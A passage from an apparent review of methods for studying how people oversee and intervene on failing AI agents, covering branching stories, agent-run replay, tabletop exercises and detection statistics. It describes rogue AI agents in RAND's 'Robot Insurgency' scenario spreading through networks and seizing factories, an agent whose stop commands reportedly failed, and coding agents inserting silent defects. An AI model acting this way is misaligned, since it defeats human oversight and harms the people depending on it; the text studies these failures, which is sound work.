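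In the hospital story, researchers could randomise the reply that participants get when they query the alert. Half would see the odd change at the top of the list, and half would see it buried further down. If 200 of the 320 participants query it, about 100 would see each version. The result would apply only to people who query alerts. To learn about everyone, the researchers would have to randomise an event that all participants meet, such as whether the 4:30 complaint comes by phone or by text.

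Health researchers randomise the same people repeatedly in what they call a micro-randomised trial. According to *MCMTC*, a guide to trial designs for digital health, the method suits questions about the short-term effects of brief interventions. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, a plan for a series of such trials, proposes randomising visitors to a mental health website at two points within one visit. A branching story could randomise an event before each of its six common decision points, with about 160 people on each side of each comparison.

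Even in a randomised experiment, comparing only people who made a certain choice can mislead. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that analysing results by something the experiment may have changed distorts the estimated effect.

Suppose researchers give 160 participants the vague alert and another 160 a specific one, "One patient removed as a duplicate." In each group, 40 people are careful, and 90 percent of them will find the error if they query the alert. Among the other 120 people, the figure is 40 percent. Only the careful people query the vague alert, but everyone queries the specific one.

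| | Vague alert | Specific alert |
|---|---|---|
| People who query | 40 | 160 |
| People who find the error | 36 | 84 |
| Share of those who query | 90% | 53% |
| Share of everyone in the group | 23% | 53% |

The vague alert led to fewer than half as many discoveries, but it seems much better if the researchers look only at people who queried. They should compare the results for everyone who received each alert.

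Researchers might also want to know whether an alert works differently for careful people. If they measure carefulness after the alert, the alert may have affected the answers, but asking beforehand how often people check an AI's work may remind them to check. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Researchers might get around it by asking the question a week before the story, in the hope that participants will have forgotten it.

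Combining a participant's choices into one score is also difficult, because people on different branches have answered different questions. In *Technology-Enhanced Items and Model–Data Misfit*, Eckerly, Jia and Jewsbury studied test questions in which the first answer determines the next question. When they scored the two answers as one item, a standard statistical model was likely to fit the data badly.

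### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to take operators through a true branching story about a failing AI system. The closest work has either the failure or the branching, but not both. Even in research on job tests, Reddock and colleagues found only three published studies of branching.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. When the drone got into difficulty, a sound alerted the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six actions. For the other groups, an AI greyed out some of the unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one, depending on the group.

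People with only one available action made better decisions than the others, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the correct action available. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or feelings of responsibility among people with two, four or six options. The study was a realistic test of choosing under time pressure, but each video showed a separate problem, so participants, unlike Dana and Tomas, did not have to deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake.

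In *Interactive Vignettes*, Lee, Sakashita and colleagues (2021) built an interactive scene in which people played noughts and crosses with a robot in a simulated design studio. The robot's behaviour depended on the participant's moves and on who won. The robot did not fail, because the researchers were testing how expressive it should be.

*Studying sequential processes of criminal defendant decision-making using a choose-your-own-adventure research paradigm* (2022) used a branching story to study the choices of people accused of crimes, because separate scenarios do not capture how one decision in a legal case depends on the decisions before it. The same reasoning applies equally to operators.

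### Fixed options, free text and video

Fixed options are easy to count and connect directly to the next scene, but they also suggest actions to participants. An operator who would never have thought of pausing the agent may do so because there is a button marked "Pause". Participants may also rarely choose an option that would not help. In the drone study, they chose to reject all the actions in under 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

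Free text shows what people think of for themselves, and it can reveal responses that the writer did not foresee, such as ringing the ward before touching the agent. But someone has to interpret it. *Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test* (2025) examined whether assessors' own beliefs, experiences and cultural backgrounds affect the scores they give. A misreading does more harm in a branching story than in a scored test, because it sends the participant down the wrong branch. A person could improvise a continuation for each unexpected answer, as the organisers of a group exercise can, but then participants would no longer get the same story.

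A sensible compromise is to let fixed options control the story and ask for free text separately. Faas and colleagues did this with three open questions about the reasoning behind each decision. In the hospital story, participants could type what they would do about the alert before the four options appear, so that their first idea would be recorded before the options could influence it.

Time limits matter here as they do in a simulator, but researchers should record how long each choice takes even when there is no limit. Twine counts the milliseconds a participant spends on each scene. In a real study, researchers could use this to distinguish Dana's two-second dismissal of the alert from a considered decision to ignore it. Twine also shows an undo arrow, which researchers need to remove if they want to study irreversible decisions.

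Video can show a crowded screen or a worried colleague without pointing out what is important, whereas a written sentence such as "one change is marked as a duplicate" draws attention to the clue. But each branch needs its own footage, so changes are expensive. There is also little evidence that video improves the results. Reddock and colleagues describe an experiment from 2006 in which 284 police officers took a test in text or on video, with or without branching. The experiment measured only the officers' opinions of the test, not how well it predicted their work. The only effect found was that officers considered the branching versions more useful.

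An interactive scene can record where people look as well as what they choose. Lee and colleagues logged how participants moved their viewpoint around the studio, and started them facing away from the robot so that they had to turn around to take part. A similar log for the hospital story could show whether Tomas scrolled down to the duplicate booking, but not whether he would make the same choice in a real hospital.

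### Replaying an agent's run

The writer of a branching story has to guess what an AI agent would do after each choice. In *ReplayRCA* (October 2026), Canale and Soulis remove the guesswork by letting the agent continue from the choice.

Researchers built a simulated back office for an online shop and recorded AI agents handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A supervisor then watches a replay of one run, which stops before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer. At each stop, the supervisor sees everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The supervisor can let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with a different one. If the supervisor replaces it, the software restores the shop to its exact state at that moment, carries out the replacement, and lets the same agent continue alone.

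An agent might succeed on a second attempt without help, so Canale and Soulis also restart it from the same moment with its original action, as a placebo. They run each version five times, and the score is the difference between the two success rates.

They also used this score to test 13 AI models that saw each run in full after it ended and knew it had failed. In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Seven of the models replaced the email with one that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. All five continuations then failed, compared with two in five for the placebo, a loss of 60 percentage points.

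The live test used 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. All five supervisors were AI models. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of the successful ones. The interventions raised the success rate on failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points, because many came at the wrong moment or did not correct the mistake, so counting interventions alone would have made the supervisors look almost perfect.

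GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45 points when it examined failed runs afterwards but only 31 when it supervised the same runs live. When supervising, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. Three other models showed no significant gap between the two tests, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. The study also used only one simulated workplace and mostly small AI agents.

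A version with human supervisors would show whether people read the record closely enough to notice a problem. The failed runs averaged 66 steps, which may be long enough to cause approval fatigue. Researchers could also freeze a run at one moment, show it to 200 people with two different alerts, and measure which alert leads to interventions that help, all without having to write any of the consequences.

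Researchers would need to adapt such a study for human participants. Each AI supervisor made between 746 and 964 checks. At 30 seconds a check, 800 checks would take a person more than six and a half hours, so the researchers would have to divide the runs among many participants. Much more than 29 percent of the runs would also have to succeed, or participants would come to expect failures.

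## What do group exercises reveal about responses to an AI crisis?

Simulators and branching stories mostly test one person at a time. A large AI failure would involve many people, including some who have never used the system but have the authority to shut it down. Researchers and governments study such groups with *tabletop exercises*, in which people take on roles, hear about an invented crisis and discuss what they would do.

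The US government held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. More than 50 experts spent four hours working through an imaginary incident, partly to help write a plan for real ones. AI companies now run exercises too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios".

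### How a tabletop exercise runs

*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of a tabletop exercise. Organisers first brief participants on their roles, their powers and how to contact each other. They then introduce *injects*, which are new information such as an email, a system alert or a news report. Some injects demand a response, while others only become useful later. Participants discuss each inject in their teams and decide what to do. A facilitator brings out disagreements and can slow down a group that agrees too quickly. The session ends with a discussion, or "hot wash", that begins the review of what worked and what did not.

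Organisers traditionally hand out injects on paper or read them aloud. Vykopal and colleagues use software that releases an inject at a set time or when a team reaches a milestone. The software can branch according to the team's decisions, and it logs what each team does. They used it to run 25 exercises between October 2024 and March 2026, with 743 participants, mostly students.

Suppose the hospital with the AI scheduling agent held an exercise for its theatre manager, its IT director, a head nurse and the agent's supplier. They are first told that three wards have reported missing patients. The IT director and the theatre manager each think the other decides whether to stop the agent. The supplier then says that nobody kept a copy of the original bookings. A test of one operator with a "Pause" button would not reveal the confusion over who decides or the lack of a backup.

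The exercise would not show whether anyone would have noticed the missing patients, because participants learned about them from the inject. It would also give little evidence about reaction time, because an exercise lasting a few hours can cover an incident lasting weeks, and the timetable largely determines how long people spend on each decision. Tabletop exercises are therefore much better for studying intervention, especially who has the authority to act and what actions are available, than for studying monitoring.

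### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The US research organisation RAND ran its two-hour "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis (the Principals Committee of the National Security Council), and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

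In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

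Fifty people took part:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

In the first turn, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would have serious consequences.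 Participants also looked for steps that made sense whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Once they knew that AI agents were the cause, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they had no list of the most vulnerable systems and no established way to work with the companies that made them. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate any response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots themselves.

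Smith and colleagues' first conclusion is that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. The scenario's writers partly guaranteed this result by withholding the attacker's identity and asking participants how to respond without it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative because it shows what a government would lose by guessing wrong. The exercise also can't show how soon officials would suspect an AI in a real crisis, because people who come to an exercise about advanced AI already have a reason to suspect one.

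### Exercises in Europe and "Intelligence Rising"

RAND has used the same format for many other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 more games, played between June 2025 and February 2026.

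The participants in three European exercises were closer to the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run it. After that, any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was of little use.

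The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because no one had agreed in advance where the line was. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. An individual operator faces similar difficulties when they have no clear threshold for stepping in and get most of their information from the system they are supervising. Finding that a threshold is missing is a useful result for an exercise, because a government could fix the problem by agreeing on one beforehand.

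"Intelligence Rising" is a longer game about how a crisis might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play countries and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions, some of them secret, without knowing what the others will do. The facilitator then decides what happens.

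Companies in the game tended to emphasise safety to governments but neglect it internally. Cooperation was difficult, and governments usually had to impose it. Teams stole one another's AI models or research secrets in game after game. A side that fell behind often used military force to stop the other from deploying the most advanced AI.

This is weak evidence about what real companies and governments would do. The game puts teams in a race and gives them conditions for winning, so it is unsurprising that they race. The findings also rely on the memories of three facilitators who helped design the game and had filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators steer the story, both deliberately and unintentionally.

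### What predicts success in an exercise

Few studies measure how well teams do in a tabletop exercise. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) analysed 76 learners, mostly students, who worked in 23 teams across five exercises of about 90 minutes each. The teams handled simulated cyberattacks and had up to 18 milestones to complete, such as blocking a suspicious address.

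The researchers rated the kind of thinking that each milestone required on a six-level scale, from remembering facts to creating something new. They rated the team's emails on the same scale and scored the mismatch from 0 (same level) to 2 (two or more levels apart). For example, if a milestone required a team to analyse an attack but the team only asked for access logs in its emails, the emails would rate one level lower and the mismatch would be 1.

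Each point of mismatch multiplied the odds of completing the milestone by 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.90. If a team with no mismatch had a 70 percent chance of success, a team with one point would have about 60 percent. But the level of the emails and the mismatch together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in results. The measure is also rough, because milestones with no emails automatically got the worst score, even though many were simple tasks that required none.

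Given one completed milestone and one missed one, a statistical model that used the full text of the emails and the log of each team's actions would rank the completed one higher about 80 percent of the time. A model that used only the thinking levels in the emails managed 54 percent, barely better than chance. The better model used what teams wrote and did while they were working on the milestone, so an instructor could use it to spot a struggling team but not to pick the best team beforehand. Borchers and colleagues did not follow anyone into a real incident, so the study has no evidence on whether performance in the exercise predicts performance in a real incident.

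### Do groups' decisions forecast real ones?

The best evidence that group exercises can predict real decisions comes from research on forecasting conflicts. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, had students play the parties in eight conflicts and interact with one another. Their decisions matched what the real parties did in 62 percent of 105 forecasts. Students who used only their judgement were right 32 percent of the time, and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, 31 percent. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, report 60 percent accuracy for role-playing groups across nine conflicts.

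So a group of novices can reproduce something about a real decision that individuals miss when they think alone. But eight conflicts is a small sample, however many forecasts were made for each. The students were also playing against people with opposing interests, whereas in "Robot Insurgency" all the participants were on the same side and the AI agents followed a script. If real rogue agents behaved differently from the script, officials might well make different decisions.

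RAND also ran the exercise only four times. All four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents, but this would happen one time in 16 even if only half of all such groups would want to. The 50 participants can't be treated as 50 independent responses, because people in the same room influence each other. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between runs.

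The participants were also not typical of those who would be in charge. RAND looked for people whose work involved AI or national security, and added others who had shown an interest in AI. At least 39 of the 43 "Intelligence Rising" games included experts. Such people may recognise an AI crisis sooner than the average minister, but they may also take an unlikely explanation too seriously.

Decisions are also easy to carry out in an exercise. A group can announce that it is shutting down a data centre, and the order succeeds unless the facilitator decides otherwise. In practice, an order can fail, as Summer Yue's commands to OpenClaw did. Drills on working systems can test whether an order works, which a discussion cannot.

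Defenders of these exercises can reply that the exercises are meant to find gaps in preparation, not to forecast. Smith and colleagues say they wanted to learn which judgements participants struggled with, and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. This answers the objection about small numbers well. If one group of senior officials can't work out who may order a shutdown, the government should settle the question, whatever other groups would have done.

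The objection about who took part is harder to answer. Two thirds of the "Robot Insurgency" participants were analysts, who may not know what the government can already do, so someone needs to check that each capability gap they identified is real. An exercise also does not show whether filling a gap would help. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups the ability to identify the attacker quickly. RAND could start to measure whether this ability helps by randomly giving it to half of 20 groups.

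### Can language models replace the participants?

Senior officials are hard to recruit, so researchers may want to have language models play their parts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a wargame that included a staged AI failure. In the game, 214 experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also simulated teams in the same game.

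Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The researchers also randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and how aggressively China responded. Only China's response had a detectable effect on the human teams. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced that pattern, but the crew's training also affected GPT-3.5. The two newer models therefore showed some relative validity, even though they matched fewer of the individual actions.

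The simulated discussions were much less realistic. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices, so these models could not show how a more cautious team would respond. Longer discussions also led to more aggressive choices, so the results depended partly on how the researchers set up the simulation.

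The question remains open for newer models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of MBA students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match the students' choices 17 to 33 percent of the time.

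The fall may be partly due to the method. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but the prompt asked each model for both rounds of decisions at once. The study also does not show how often two groups of students would agree, so it is hard to know whether 54 percent is low.

On this evidence, models can help organisers try out a scenario before people play it, but they can't replace the people whose responses a study is meant to measure. They may be more useful as the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes an exercise in which an AI played Russia against a team representing NATO allies. In a future "Robot Insurgency", a model could play the rogue agents and react to each decision, while the officials under study remained human.

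## How is a response turned into a measurement?

Suppose a participant in the email simulator stops the agent 90 seconds after its first wrong deletion. They may have spent 80 of those seconds unaware of the problem, or they may have noticed at once and spent 80 seconds looking for the stop button. A clearer warning would help only if they had not noticed, so researchers try to record four parts of a response separately:

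| Part of the response | Evidence in the email simulator | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The participant looks at or opens the list of deletions | People can look at an error without seeing it |
| Diagnosing | The participant explains what they think the agent is doing | They may have worked it out only because someone asked |
| Acting | The software logs when they press "stop" | The right action may have been a guess |
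| Recovering | They restore the deleted messages and check for others | Someone who stopped the agent early has little to restore |

The order can vary. A cautious participant may stop the agent first and work out what went wrong afterwards, which is often sensible.

A successful recovery is easy to overlook because it leaves no damage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), tells manufacturers to record "close calls", in which someone makes an error that could cause harm but corrects it in time. A record of only final outcomes would count these as ordinary successes.

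### Recording methods that change behaviour

Software logs disturb participants least, because the computer records clicks, keystrokes and times in the background. But researchers can't tell from a log whether a participant is reading carefully or daydreaming.

Eye trackers fill part of this gap. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma, Cabrall and colleagues, 2018), 86 people watched six dials for about ten minutes and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a limit. People who more often glanced at the right dial during a crossing also detected more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. For single crossings the correlation was only 0.31, so gaze was a better guide to how attentive a person was overall than to whether they had caught a particular event. Dials are also an easy case, because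 detecting a crossing takes little more than looking at the right dial, whereas a person can look at an AI agent's report for a long time without seeing that it is wrong.

Researchers can test what people have understood by freezing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions such as "How many messages has the agent deleted in the past minute?" The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws on 14 earlier reviews and covers 38 measurement tools, found limited evidence for most of them. SAGAT had some of the most extensive evidence of validity, but there were concerns about its usability.

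De Winter and colleagues are more critical of freeze questions, objecting that the answers depend on what people can remember and that the freeze interrupts the task. In their experiment, they blanked the screen every 90 seconds and asked about the dials. The answers were only weakly related to how many crossings people detected. However, this was one simple task that did not require people to remember where a pointer was, so freeze questions may work better when operators have to build up a picture of a whole plant.

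In a study of silent failures, a question asked while the simulation is frozen can alert participants to the failure. Participants asked about deletions, for example, will start to watch them. Researchers can hide the relevant question among unrelated ones or save it until after the staged failure. They can also freeze the simulation for only half of the participants and check whether that half catches more failures than the other half.

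Thinking aloud, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work, gives much richer information. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, encouraged 12 employees of a large technology company to do this while using an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The participants' comments and later interviews helped to explain why checking was hard, which a log would not have shown. People found the agent's record of its steps long and repetitive, and some changed their minds during the task about what would count as correct.

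Thinking aloud, where people explain each step as they work, may make them more careful than they would be alone. The FDA accepts the method while a device is still in development but not in the final validation test, because it does not reflect how people actually use a device.

Interviews afterwards avoid this problem, but people forget things and often don't know they made an error. The FDA therefore treats interviews as a supplement to observation. In one of its invented examples, three participants start to flush the tubing of a drip while it is still attached to the patient. When interviewed, they explain that the options on the screen confused them. Two others who made no error report the same confusion, which observation alone would have missed.

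### Signal detection theory

The *catch rate* is the share of staged failures or dangerous actions that people detect or block, and the *miss rate* is the share they don't. A high catch rate does not prove that an operator can recognise danger, because people can raise it just by blocking more actions. Researchers also need to know how often people raise a *false alarm* by warning about or blocking something safe.

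Signal detection theory uses the two rates to measure separately how well people tell dangerous cases from safe ones and how readily they block cases in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the mathematics.

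Imagine that every request from an AI agent gives the operator an impression of danger, weak or strong. Dangerous requests make a stronger impression on average, but both kinds vary, so some safe requests look worse than some dangerous ones. The operator blocks every request whose impression exceeds a certain level, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of dangerous and safe requests, measured in standard deviations. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages is written *c*, which is positive when the operator is reluctant to block and negative when they block readily.

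With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, because half of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0.

Suppose an operator called Ines reviews 100 dangerous requests and 100 safe ones. She blocks 66 of the dangerous ones and 20 of the safe ones. Since *z*(0.66) is 0.4125 and *z*(0.20) is −0.8416, her *d′* is about 1.25 and her *c* about 0.21. Under the theory's assumptions, if she saw one dangerous and one safe request side by side, she would pick out the dangerous one about 81 percent of the time.

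The table compares Ines with Karl, who blocks more readily, and Ruth, who blocks everything. The last row shows Ines with an improved screen.

| Operator | Dangerous requests blocked | Safe requests blocked | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 66% | 20% | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| Karl | 87% | 45% | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| Ruth | 100% | 100% | 0 | Too extreme to calculate |
| Ines, improved screen | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

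Ruth blocks every request, so she has a perfect catch rate and no sensitivity. The formula can't give a *d′* for her because *z*(1) is infinite, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set *d′* to 0 when both rates are 100 percent. A value of 0 makes sense because her decision to block a request gives no information about whether it is dangerous.

Karl catches 21 more dangerous requests than Ines but also blocks 25 more safe ones, and he is no better at telling the two apart. A company might still prefer him if one missed request could destroy its database. The choice also depends on *prevalence*, the share of cases in which something is wrong. Prevalence can affect how people respond.

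Knowing whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed helps researchers choose a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because they become more reluctant to report a fault, and remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at spotting faults. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation can also shift the criterion, changing how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient and therefore which errors the analyst makes.

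The theory assumes that the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Yes-or-no decisions aren't enough to check this, so researchers can ask operators to rate their suspicion, for example from 1 to 6, and then calculate the catch and false-alarm rates for every possible cut-off.

Staging only a few failures can distort *d′*. If an operator catches every failure, the hit rate *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite, so researchers commonly subtract half a catch before calculating the rate. An operator who catches ten out of ten then gets a rate of 95 percent, and one who catches two out of two gets 75 percent. If both have a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, their *d′* values are 2.49 and 1.52, and the difference comes entirely from the number of failures they saw.

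### Participants who never respond

Response times have a similar problem, because some participants never respond. Suppose ten people use screen A and ten use screen B, and the scenario ends two minutes after the failure. With screen A, five people respond, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. With screen B, nine people respond, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90 and 100 seconds.

The two groups respond identically for the first 50 seconds, but after that only people with screen B continue to catch the failure. If researchers drop everyone who didn't respond, the average is 30 seconds for A and 53 seconds for B. A looks much faster because its average leaves out the slower participants, who didn't respond at all. Counting non-responders as 120 seconds would be less misleading but still wrong, because they might have responded at 121 seconds or never.

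*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, records the time of someone who has not responded after 120 seconds as "more than 120 seconds". It produces a curve showing the share of people who have not yet responded at each moment. With screen A, the curve falls to 50 percent after 50 seconds and then stays flat, which suggests that people who had not noticed by then were unlikely to notice soon. With screen B, the curve keeps falling to 10 percent.

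The method can also use data from people who leave early. Suppose one person using screen A has not responded when their computer crashes after 35 seconds. By then, three of the ten people have responded, so 70 percent have not. Six people remain under observation, and one of them responds at 40 seconds. The estimated share who have not responded is now 70 percent × 5/6, or about 58 percent. This calculation is valid only if the crash was unrelated to how quickly the person would have responded. If people quit because the agent's behaviour confuses them, the curve will make operators look quicker to respond than they are.

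Speed is not always worth measuring. The FDA accepts time as a measure of success only when speed matters medically, as it does with a defibrillator.

### The first failure

Participants expect trouble once they have met one failure, so their response to the first failure is the most informative about live oversight. The FDA applies similar reasoning to tests of defibrillators sold to the public, in which each participant should have only one session because further attempts would be irrelevant to actual use.

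Researchers can't calculate *d′* for an individual from only one observation, so they have to combine data from different people. Stanislaw and Todorov advise doing this only for people with comparable sensitivity and criteria.

Studies that stage one failure per person need many participants to rule out a high error rate. Suppose 15 people each meet one staged failure and all respond correctly. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁵, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.18. At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 18 percent. To bring that limit below 5 percent, researchers would need 59 people with no errors, and to bring it below 1 percent they would need 299.

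Comparing two designs also takes many participants. If 50 percent of operators catch the first failure with one screen and 70 percent catch it with another, researchers need about 93 people per screen to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Groups of 15 are common in medical device testing because the FDA recommends at least that many people from each distinct user group. The agency cites a 2003 study of 60 people using one piece of software, in which samples of 15 revealed at least 90 percent of the known problems and 97 percent on average. But the FDA states that validation tests are meant to find the part of the design that causes an error, not to measure how often the error occurs. A test with 15 people may well be enough to learn that a stop button is hard to find, but it is far too small to show that operators rarely miss it.

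### "Looks Fine to Me"

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) combined many of these measures in a study of people who oversee AI agents. The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist. A long conversation did not necessarily mean the person was being careful, because they might only be typing "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

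The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, an AI coding agent did one task correctly, put a silent defect into another and failed visibly on the third. Automatic checks passed the correct code and the code with the silent defect, but rejected the visible failure with a comment that exposed the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before they could hand in their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

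Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but the design almost guaranteed this by not letting them hand in the work until the checks passed.

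Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people believe they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants' own sense of how well they had overseen the AI was a poor guide to how well they had actually done it. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone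 who gave low ones.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned interface for their web agent on 12 people. It helped them find errors faster but made little difference to their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. If the researchers had measured only speed, they would have judged the new interface a success.

Behavioural oversight was almost universal among the programmers, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each of the 71 tasks:

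| Step reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, bringing the total fixed to 28. The largest drop was between general checking and relevant checking. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, might not reveal this. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

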